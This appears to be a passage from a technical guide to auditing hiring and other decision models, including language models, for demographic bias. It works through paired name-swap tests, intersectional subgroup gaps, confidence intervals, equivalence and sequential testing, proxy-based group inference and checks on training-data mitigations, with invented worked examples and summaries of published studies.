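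net gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 points

share of pairs with different answers = (953 + 443) ÷ 24,024 = 5.8%

McNemar's test checks whether such a split could easily arise by chance. Its statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443), or about 186, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against women would have missed the bias in their favour.

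An audit report should include both the number of changed decisions and the net gap, because a small net gap can hide many changes. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3.01 points. A candidate who loses an interview because of their name is not helped when another candidate gains one. But some of the changes may have little to do with race, because a model can react to any change of name. Testing pairs in which both names signal the same group would show how common such reactions are.

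The result of a paired test also depends on which output is compared. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports average score changes of 0.0013 to 0.0074 across nine kinds of altered application, all within a tolerance of 0.02. But candidates moved by an average of 4 to 5 places in a pool of 100, which can change who gets an interview if an employer sees only the top ten. One kind of alteration passed the test on scores but exceeded the limit on rank changes.

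When a counterfactual test changes a model's decision, it gives the auditor a specific case to investigate, which a group ratio does not provide. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that these tests located biased decisions better than group statistics did, although its authors trained the audited models themselves and used only two datasets. They also caution that a changed decision shows what influences the model but does not establish what causes discrimination in the world.

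A model can pass a paired test and still have a group gap. Suppose a model penalises career breaks, and more women than men have taken them. Changing the name from "Mary" to "Mark" leaves the break in place, so the decision stays the same and the model passes. Ceccon and colleagues call features like this proxies, because they correlate with a protected attribute. Group measures can detect the effect of a proxy but can't show whether the model also reacts to the name, so an auditor needs both.

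### Bias against intersections of groups

Suppose half the men and half the women in the audit set belong to an ethnic minority, and the model's selections divide as follows.

| | Majority | Minority | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 175 of 500 (35%) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Women | 240 of 500 (48%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) |
| Both | 415 of 1,000 (41.5%) | 415 of 1,000 (41.5%) | 830 of 2,000 (41.5%) |

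The impact ratio is 0.84 for sex and exactly 1 for ethnicity. But minority women have a selection rate of 28% against 55% for minority men, a ratio of 0.51. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Their remedy, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states it, is to set a limit ε on the largest gap between any subgroup in a chosen collection and everyone outside it:

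largest value of |P(selected, in subgroup) − P(selected, outside subgroup)| ≤ ε

For minority women, the gap is 46% − 28% = 18 percentage points. Checking four subgroups is easy, but the number of combinations grows quickly as an auditor adds age, disability and religion. Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the subgroup with the largest gap is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard machine-learning methods can often find it in practice.

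Real models show the same pattern. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT gave female or Black candidates higher average scores than comparable white men. Women's scores accounted for this result, and Black men scored lower than white men. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a study of CV retrieval by Wilson and Caliskan, in which white-associated names were favoured in 85% of comparisons and Black men fared worst.

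*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports that the best language model had an impact ratio of 0.809 by race, just above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. When the researchers combined race with gender, every language model fell below that threshold. The paper also tested a hiring product called Match Score, which did better than the language models on every measure, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

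Auditors disagree about what makes a bias intersectional. A common approach flags a subgroup if it fares worse than each of its component groups. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, object that two separate biases can produce this result just by adding up. They measure how far the subgroup departs from the sum of the separate effects. With equal numbers in each cell, the formula is:

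interaction = subgroup rate − rate for first group − rate for second group + overall rate

For minority women, this is 28 − 38 − 41.5 + 41.5 = −10 points. Their rate is 10 points lower than expected from the separate effects of sex and ethnicity.

Rahul and colleagues tested the common approach and their own method on 150 artificial datasets that contained no interactions. The common approach wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups in each dataset, while their method flagged an average of 0.09. They then had 13 open language models attribute traits such as anxiety to 10,000 invented Indian people. Their method flagged 3.0% of subgroups on average. The largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation.

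Measuring interaction is useful for finding the cause of a disparity, but a lack of interaction is a poor reason to dismiss one. If minority women had a low selection rate because a bias against women only added to a bias against the minority, they would be just as badly off as if the two biases had interacted. Rahul and colleagues say that their measure captures interaction, not harm. An auditor should therefore report each subgroup's selection rate first, then use the interaction to investigate why a rate is low.

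### Language models that screen applicants

An employer can ask a language model to select or reject each applicant, score applicants, rank a batch or write a recommendation. The group measures apply directly to select-or-reject decisions if the auditor uses the employer's actual instructions and settings. For rankings, the auditor can count how many applicants from each group reach the interview list. Written recommendations need other measures, such as how often the model describes women as warm and men as decisive.

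When a model gives scores, its bias can be measured without choosing a cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified one, with ties counting as half. The AUC gap is the difference in AUC between two groups. If the invented model's decisions are treated as scores of 1 and 0, its AUC is 0.85 for each sex, so the gap is zero.

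In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured the AUC gap between men and women in GPT-4.1-mini's predictions, using only the model's inputs and outputs. The model read short biographies and predicted each person's occupation, with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Querying a commercial model on all of the roughly 50,000 available biographies is expensive, so the auditors trained two small substitute models to fit the scores they had already collected. One substitute made the gap as large as the known scores allowed, and the other made it as small as possible. The auditors then queried GPT-4.1-mini on the biographies where the two substitutes disagreed most, and repeated the process as the range of possible gaps narrowed.

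The gap in the biographies was about 0.02 to 0.045. The method needed an average of 340 queries to estimate it to within 0.02, compared with 1,748 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. In a second test, on a hate-speech detector with a planted gap of about 0.14, it needed 144 queries compared with 5,956. An error of 0.02 is as big as the smallest gap in the biographies, so the estimate could not always distinguish a small gap from none. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that the true gap may lie outside the range when the substitutes differ greatly from the audited model.

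The AUC gap can fail to show bias that matters in hiring. If a model subtracted 10 points from every woman's score, the women's ranking relative to each other would not change, and neither would their AUC. But if the employer used the same cut-off for everyone, fewer women would get interviews. An auditor who uses the AUC gap should therefore also compare selection rates at the employer's cut-off.

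Names are only one way to signal identity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Each of five language models estimated salaries both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

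A further test on 300 CVs separated the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent effect of gender therefore came from the wording of the descriptions. This effect can still be harmful, since real applicants and their referees may use such wording, but an employer would need a different remedy for it.

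*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels as signals of a user's race in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the difference also depended on the signal. If an auditor varies only names and finds no bias, the model may still be biased when applicants' CVs reveal their background in other ways.

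The format of a test can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The average gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points.

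The models ranked four identical applications under different names as equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually identified both as tests of fairness. These ties don't show how a model would rank real candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups of applications of varying quality, rotating the names so that each ethnic group appeared equally often at each quality level and position in the list. In these rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect.

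To see what their method could detect, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They warn against treating their result as a fairness certificate. Planting a known bias is worth copying, because a finding of no bias means little unless the test could have detected bias.

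### Why general benchmarks may not predict behaviour

Developers often test language models for bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of short questions. A question in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) may describe two people and ask which of them stole something, without giving enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown". *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on questions that combined race with gender or with social class. The models did well on the ambiguous questions, but they answered "unknown" so often that few other answers remained for measuring fairness. A model that screens job applicants has to choose between people, so its caution on BBQ may not carry over to screening.

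Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested in *Bias in Language Models* whether benchmark results predict behaviour in realistic use. They ran three benchmark-style tests of gender stereotypes about occupations on seven language models. In one, the models had to identify whom the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The same models then wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Choosing the least biased model by its benchmark results was no better than choosing at random. Results on the three writing tasks were largely uncorrelated with each other, so even a realistic test may be a poor predictor of bias in a different use.

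None of those tasks involved hiring, and newer models may behave differently, but other studies support the same conclusion. Keita and colleagues report that Sorokovikova and colleagues found negligible bias in benchmark answers but marked bias in advice on salary negotiation. Keita and colleagues also describe hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

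An audit that uses realistic applications can still mislead if the auditor changes the proportions of groups or labels. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that language models looked fairer on test sets with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of positive and negative labels than on data with realistic proportions. For example, if the auditor of the invented hiring model chose an audit set in which half of the women were qualified, to match the men, the model would select 45% of each sex, and the 7-point gap would disappear even though the model had not changed.

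## Sample size, uncertainty and missing group data

The invented hiring model selected 38% of women and 45% of men, so its impact ratio is 0.84. That ratio is exact for the 2,000 applicants in the audit set, but most claims are about a wider population, and another 2,000 applicants from that population would give a somewhat different ratio. For the wider population, 0.84 is only a point estimate, and an auditor needs to know how far it might be from the true value before comparing it with a threshold.

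### An interval for the impact ratio

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a ratio, statisticians work with the logarithm, because chance errors in a ratio are lopsided while errors in its logarithm roughly follow a symmetrical bell curve. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, depends on the selection rates and the numbers of women and men selected:

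standard error = √[(1 − 0.38)/380 + (1 − 0.45)/450] = 0.0534

About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the limits are:

lower limit = 0.844 × e^(−1.96 × 0.0534) = 0.76

upper limit = 0.844 × e^(+1.96 × 0.0534) = 0.94

This interval contains the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, so the verdict again depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor must prove a breach, the whole interval would have to be below 0.8, so the model passes. If the provider must prove compliance, the whole interval would have to be above 0.8, so the model fails.

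A result this close to the threshold can also change with how the computer carries out the calculations. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, varied only this while keeping the models and records fixed. One language model had to classify people as employed or not. Its selection rates for men and women differed by 5.67 points with precise arithmetic and by 4.17 points when numbers were stored in 8 bits. With a tolerance of 5 points, the model failed with precise arithmetic and passed with 8-bit storage. The 95% interval for the precise version ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the sample could not establish whether the gap was above or below the tolerance.

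In Zhang and Chu's main set of models, the cheaper configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the tolerance, and none of the other 43. They made this comparison after seeing the results, and found an exception when they used a different decision threshold. A narrow interval therefore does not replace testing the model in the configuration the employer will use.

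### How many people an audit needs

With more applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow. Its lower limit reaches 0.8 when 1.96 standard errors equal ln(0.844/0.8), or 0.0541. With n people in each group:

n = 1.96² × (0.62/0.38 + 0.55/0.45) ÷ 0.0541² ≈ 3,750

Even then, a model with a true ratio of 0.844 would have only about a 50% chance of passing, because about half of all samples will give a lower ratio, which puts the lower limit below 0.8. The probability that a compliant model passes is the power of the test. To raise it from 50% to 80%, the auditor replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84, and for 90% with 1.96 + 1.28.

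| Power | People per group if the 95% interval must lie above 0.8 | People per group if the 90% interval must lie above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,750 | 2,640 |
| 80% | 7,660 | 6,040 |
| 90% | 10,260 | 8,360 |

The last column gives a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end. A provider can therefore show with 95% confidence that the ratio isn't too low if the interval's lower limit is above the minimum acceptable ratio. For the invented model, the lower limit is 0.77, which is still too low.

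The required numbers are large because 0.844 is close to the threshold. If the true ratio were 0.9, about 1,520 people per group would give 80% power under the stricter standard. An auditor doesn't know the true ratio in advance, so *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends planning from a pilot sample or earlier audits of a comparable system.

### Equivalence testing

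An ordinary significance test assumes there is no disparity, and the model passes unless the data contradict that assumption. A model with a real disparity is therefore more likely to pass when the sample is small. If a model selected 9 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women, its impact ratio would be 0.56, but the 95% interval would run from 0.23 to 1.37, so the difference would not be statistically significant. With a million applicants, the same test would fail a model for a gap too small to matter.

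Huang and Hooker instead propose equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation for showing that two medicines have nearly the same effect. The test starts by assuming that the disparity is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data contradict this in both directions. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% interval must lie within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.8, neither sex's selection rate may be below 80% of the other's, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates must lie between −0.223 and +0.223. The invented model fails because its interval, −0.257 to −0.081, extends below −0.223.

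In their protocol, the verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "insufficient information". A model fails only if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, so the invented model would get "insufficient information". This describes the evidence better than the other two verdicts, but it leaves open who bears the burden of proof. If no more data arrive, the employer still has to decide whether to use the model. Huang and Hooker insist that "insufficient information" isn't a pass and want the next step fixed in advance.

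Putting the burden on the provider gives the provider a reason to collect enough data, but it can be harsh on small employers. Even a model that selected exactly 45% of men and 45% of women would need about 420 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

Auditors also have reason to require strict proof before declaring a breach, because a false accusation can do harm. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, check whether a lower confidence limit for the disparity exceeds the tolerance. In the invented model, the gap in selection rates is 7 points, and its lower limit at 95% confidence is 3.4 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor can report a gap but not a breach. For early screening, Tang and colleagues use tests that miss fewer real breaches but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. An auditor could screen first and then collect more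 data on whatever the screening flagged.

All of these methods need the right standard error. A pricing or hiring model usually gives the same output for the same input, so the uncertainty comes from which people are in the sample. The formulas above allow for this. Many audits instead fit a regression, and the textbook standard errors for regression assume random variation in the output itself. When Huang and Hooker corrected the standard errors in an analysis of 34 Illinois car insurers, some changed by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction.

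### Testing many groups

If an auditor tests 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The impact ratio makes false alarms more likely, because the auditor uses the same data to find the groups with the lowest and highest selection rates and to compare them. If a model selected people from every group at the same underlying rate of 40%, and the audit set contained ten groups of 50 people, chance alone would typically produce an impact ratio of about 0.6.

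The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the risk permitted for each falls from 5% to 0.25%, and each interval becomes about 1.5 times as wide. A large disparity can still be detected with these wider intervals. In the earlier breakdown, the model selected 28% of 500 minority women and 55% of 500 minority men, a ratio of 0.51. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.60. After a correction for 20 tests, the upper limit is still only 0.65, so the auditor has proved a breach of the 0.8 threshold.

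The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group's true disparity were exactly at the tolerance. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 20 groups and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the next, 1.5% for the one after that, and so on. The auditor flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

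Whether the auditor needs to correct for testing several groups depends on the verdict. If the model passes only when a separate test at the 5% level shows compliance for every group, the risk of wrongly passing it stays at 5% or less without a correction, because a group with a real breach would have to pass its own test. Power is lower, however, since each extra group is another chance for a compliant model to fail. If the report instead lists the groups for which the provider has shown compliance, the auditor needs a correction because each entry is another chance for error.

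*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method for calculating limits that hold for all groups at once. The method creates hundreds of new audit sets by drawing records at random from the original, with replacement. In each new set, it adjusts each group's error for group size and finds the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest errors determines the margin for every group. Unlike Bonferroni, the method accounts for overlap between groups. Young women, for example, also belong to the groups "women" and "young people", so errors in the three groups tend to move together.

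Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, whose developer had argued that a high-risk label was equally informative for Black and white defendants. Simultaneous limits for subgroups by race, sex and age supported this claim for several subgroups of Black defendants, but not for all. Cherian and Candès also searched for subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. They flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every subgroup of people under 25.

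The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with 100 records, limits meant to hold 90% of the time held 84% of the time. The method also confirmed only 15% of the groups that truly met the target, compared with 74% with 1,600 records.

Cherian and Candès apply stricter error control to statements that a model treats a group adequately, because they consider false reassurance worse than a false flag. Tang and colleagues apply stricter control to declaring a breach. They disagree about whether applicants or providers should bear the consequences of a mistake, which statistics can't settle.

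### Audits that continue as data arrive

An auditor who monitors a model in use may want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, but ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated checks. If the auditor checks the accumulated data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Each round reveals the decisions for one man and one woman, with 1 for selected and 0 for rejected:

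new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's decision − woman's decision)]

The stake, λ, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the gambler sets it using only earlier rounds. If λ is 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when the model selects only the man and shrinks by 20% when it selects only the woman. If the true selection rates are equal, no betting strategy can make wealth grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every round and report unfairness once wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. For the invented model, a gambler who knew the best fixed stake would need roughly 600 pairs. A real auditor would usually need more, because they have to learn the stake from the data.

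This version tests for any gap at all. To allow a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues subtract it from the difference in each round and split the starting wealth between two gamblers, who bet on opposite directions of bias. The number of rounds then grows roughly with 1/(gap − tolerance)². With a gap of 7 points and a tolerance of 5, the test would need at least 12 times as many rounds as with no tolerance. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to several streams of data, with a separate wealth for each.

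In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test stayed within its permitted false alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method at a given false alarm rate. Repeated ordinary tests were sometimes faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Low wealth in the betting test doesn't prove that a model is fair. A provider with the burden of proof would need to bet against the opposite assumption, that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

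### Choosing which cases to query

Hartmann and colleagues used fewer queries by choosing the biographies on which their substitute models disagreed most. Ajarra and Basu choose queries in a similar way for audits of several groups. Their auditor begins with a set of candidate rules for how the model's decisions might differ between groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the provider returns only the differences between the decisions. The auditor sends only queries on which the remaining candidates disagree, and uses each answer to eliminate candidates.

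Ajarra and Basu express the saving in terms of how fast the number of queries grows as the estimate becomes more accurate. With random sampling, an estimate ten times as accurate needs about 100 times as many queries. Their method needs at most about 10 times as many, although the starting number depends on how complicated the candidate rules are. After 1,000 queries, their method's error was generally much smaller than that of random sampling or of reconstructing the whole model. Reconstruction could do better when the true model was among the candidates, because it then recovered the model exactly and had almost no error.

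Choosing queries carefully doesn't reduce the number of people an audit needs. If the auditor has applications from only 2,000 people, even the best selection can only reproduce the result of querying all 2,000, and the interval from 0.76 to 0.94 remains.

### When the auditor doesn't know an applicant's group

Suppose that 300 more people applied without stating their sex, and that the model selected 130 of them. The auditor can calculate the most extreme ratios that these missing answers allow. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is lowest if all 130 selected applicants were men and all 170 rejected applicants were women:

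lowest ratio = (380/1,170) ÷ (580/1,130) = 0.63

It is highest in the reverse case:

highest ratio = (510/1,130) ÷ (450/1,170) = 1.17

Although sex is unknown for only 13% of the applicants, the model might strongly favour men or might favour women. These bounds do not account for chance, and adding 95% intervals around each extreme widens the range to about 0.57 to 1.29.

Many auditors would leave the 300 people out and report 0.84. This is reasonable only if the missing answers are unrelated to sex or selection, which auditors can't check from the records. For example, women who expect discrimination might be less willing to state their sex. It is better to contact a random sample of the 300 and ask them their sex.

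*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) derives the narrowest range of disparities consistent with the available data when one dataset records decisions but not group membership, and another links group membership to proxies such as surname or address. The range narrows if the proxies predict group membership better or the auditor adds assumptions. Reporting the range shows how much uncertainty the missing labels create, which a single estimate would hide.

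### Inferring the group from a name or address

A first name often indicates sex. To infer race in the United States, analysts commonly combine surname and address:

P(group, given surname and area) is proportional to P(group, given surname) × P(area, given group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and white people are three times as likely as Black people to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for white, so the applicant has a 0.6 / 1.8 = 33% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives.

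Errors in these inferences bias the audit. If the auditor infers sex wrongly for 10% of the men and 10% of the women, at random, each inferred group contains some people of the other sex and the two selection rates move closer together:

apparent gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × error rate) = 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 points

The impact ratio rises from 0.84 to 0.87. With an error rate of 20%, the gap appears to be 4.2 points, within a tolerance of 5. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

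The bias can also exaggerate the gap when the errors are correlated with selection. Suppose a model selects 45% of white applicants, 45% of Black applicants who live in mostly white areas and 30% of Black applicants who live in mostly Black areas, and half of the Black applicants live in each kind of area. The true gap is 7.5 points. An auditor who infers race from address alone will count the Black applicants in white areas as white and report a gap of 15 points.

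In their Illinois insurance analysis, Huang and Hooker classed a zip code as a minority area if at least half its residents were non-white. They found that all 34 insurers quoted higher premiums in minority areas than in white areas of comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, so this address-based label supports conclusions about places. They present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer, and note that using a proxy for race biases the estimated disparity.

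An auditor who knows the true group of some people can measure the error. In the example with a 10% error rate, dividing the apparent gap of 5.6 points by 0.8 recovers the true gap of 7. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses a small labelled sample to calculate bounds on gaps in selection and error rates. Its experiments used probabilities of race for 150,000 people and the true race of only 1,500 of them. The labelled people should be a random sample, because people who volunteer their race may differ from those who don't.

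### Rules that drop very small groups

New York City's rules let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the audit data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that the city should repeal this rule because the people it removes are often those most vulnerable to bias. In data that matched the city's population, the rule would allow auditors to omit Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people in the "some other race" category. Multiracial women and multiracial men each make up less than 2% of the population but together exceed 3%, so dividing the category by sex could let an auditor omit them.

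Auditors defend such exclusions by saying that small samples are unreliable. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for their test to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects 90% of applicants overall, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. If the model rejects half of all applicants, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of 10, provided at least 9 are rejected.

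But the reliability of a group's selection rate depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the data. In an audit of 2,000 applicants, 2% is 40 people, and a selection rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In an audit of a million, 2% is 20,000 people, and the margin is 0.7 points. In both audits, the rule allows the auditor to drop a group just below the cut-off.

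Ferrara and colleagues keep small groups in the analysis but calculate their uncertainty differently. When any of the counts of selected and rejected people, inside or outside the group, is below 30, they replace the usual interval with a Bayesian one. This method starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the data. If a model selected 4 of 20 people in a group, a simple version of this calculation would put the group's true selection rate between 8% and 42%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) favors confidence intervals over earlier Bayesian estimates, but notes that estimates for extremely small groups remain uncertain.

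An auditor can't tell from an interval of 8% to 42% whether the model treats the group fairly. Readers can still learn from it that the group exists, that its selection rate may be very low and that the auditor needs more data. If 20 people from that group apply each year, the auditor could combine several years of applications, provided the employer runs them all through the same version of the model.

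## Checking that bias in the training data was reduced

When a provider reports that it "addressed bias in the training data", it may mean that it examined the data, that it applied a mitigation, or that the mitigation worked. Each claim needs separate evidence. A table of past hiring rates by sex shows that someone examined the data, and a log can show that a mitigation ran. Finding out whether the mitigation worked requires comparing results with and without it.

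*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by outside vendors, shows that a mitigation can run and have no effect. The researchers applied a mitigation step to a system's predictions for about 42,000 records 20 times, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). For gender, the step changed no predictions in any run, though a log would have correctly recorded that the provider had applied a mitigation. The false positive rate remained 56% for women and 41% for men.

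The earlier mitigation claim for the hiring model covers only the labels in its training data. If the provider also says the model became fairer, it needs a separate claim about the model's decisions.

### Measuring bias in the data

Suppose the provider trained the hiring model on 1,000 past records, 600 of men and 400 of women. The employer had hired 300 of the men and 100 of the women. An auditor can calculate five indicators from such data. The last three results in the table are also invented.

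| Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Group's share of the records ÷ its share of the target population | Women: 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8 |
| Outcome rate | Hired ÷ all records in the group | Men 50%, women 25% |
| Label error | Labels a review panel overturns ÷ labels it reviews | Among people not hired: men 5%, women 20% |
| Missing values | Records with no value for a feature ÷ all records in the group | Length of last job: men 4%, women 15% |
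| Predictability of the group | AUC of a model that guesses sex from the other features | 0.80, where 0.5 is chance |

The target population for the first indicator is the people who will apply for the jobs. They may differ from past applicants and from the country's population.

The 25-point gap in outcome rates could reflect discrimination by the employer or better qualifications among the men, and the panel's review helps to separate the two explanations. If the panel is right, the employer wrongly rejected 60 of the 300 women and 15 of the 300 men it turned down. Correcting those labels would raise the hiring rate to 40% for women and 52.5% for men, so label error accounts for half the gap. The panel should judge the applications without seeing the applicant's sex or the original decision.

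If the provider fills each missing value with the average for all applicants, it replaces real differences with a guess more often for women than for men. Galdon Clavell therefore recommends checking that the provider documented how it filled the gaps.

An AUC of 0.80 means the data contain strong proxies for sex. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar measurement on the internal features of models that diagnose disease from X-rays. The better these features predicted a patient's demographic group, the larger the model's gap in error rates between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that picked out healthy patients, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected a collapsed lung. But a model can encode a patient's sex without using it, so a high AUC is only a reason to test the model's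 decisions for bias.

### Changing the data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe four ways to treat biased data before training. The simplest is to delete the protected attribute and the features most correlated with it. They found that deleting the attribute alone does not always remove the discrimination. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias.

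Relabelling changes some past outcomes. A ranking model picks the borderline cases, which are the rejected women who came closest to being hired and the hired men who came closest to being rejected. In the invented data, changing 60 labels in each group would bring both hiring rates to 40%. The auditor should ask for the list of changed records, because the provider has a lot of discretion over which 120 people to relabel.

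Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts during training. The weight compares the actual number of records with the number there would be if hiring were unrelated to sex:

weight = expected number ÷ actual number

| | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 100 | 400 × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 160 | 1.6 |
| Women not hired | 300 | 400 × 600 ÷ 1,000 = 240 | 0.8 |
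| Hired men | 300 | 600 × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 240 | 0.8 |
| Men not hired | 300 | 600 × 600 ÷ 1,000 = 360 | 1.2 |

With these weights, the hiring rate is 160 ÷ 400 = 40% for women and 240 ÷ 600 = 40% for men. In training, a mistake about a hired woman now counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man.

If a training method cannot use weights, resampling reaches the expected numbers by copying some records and removing others, either at random or starting with borderline cases. In Kamiran and Calders's experiments, relabelling and resampling borderline cases first were especially effective at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy.

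An auditor who recalculates the weights needs to know which formula the provider used. *FairBalance* (2021), which aims for equalised odds, gives each record a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number of records in that group with the same outcome. The weights would be 4 for hired women, 1.33 for women not hired and 2 for all men. These weights also equalise the hiring rates, but at 50%.

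Providers can also transform features. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared four methods by measuring the processed data separately from any model. Reweighing gave equal outcome rates across groups on every dataset. A method that replaces the features with a new representation also scored well, but distorted the data so much that it might be unusable. Another method, which edits features to weaken their link with the group, barely changed the scores, as expected, because it leaves the labels unchanged. Measuring only the data can therefore miss a mitigation's effect.

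Changes made during or after training need different checks. During training, a provider can train a second model to predict a person's group from the main model's predictions, and train the main model to make the second model less accurate. An auditor needs the training code to check this. After training, a provider can change the cut-off for a group. The auditor can check this without retraining the model, by comparing decisions with and without the change. However, using separate cut-offs for men and women may itself be unlawful.

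### Comparing before and after

ISO/IEC's technical specification on unwanted bias, TS 12791, places acceptance criteria at the start of a system's life and separates static testing of the data from dynamic testing. An auditor can likewise use static tests to check the data and dynamic tests to run the models trained on it. The European standards bodies approved the specification in October 2024 for provisional application, initially for three years, and planned to ask their members after two years whether it could become a full European standard.

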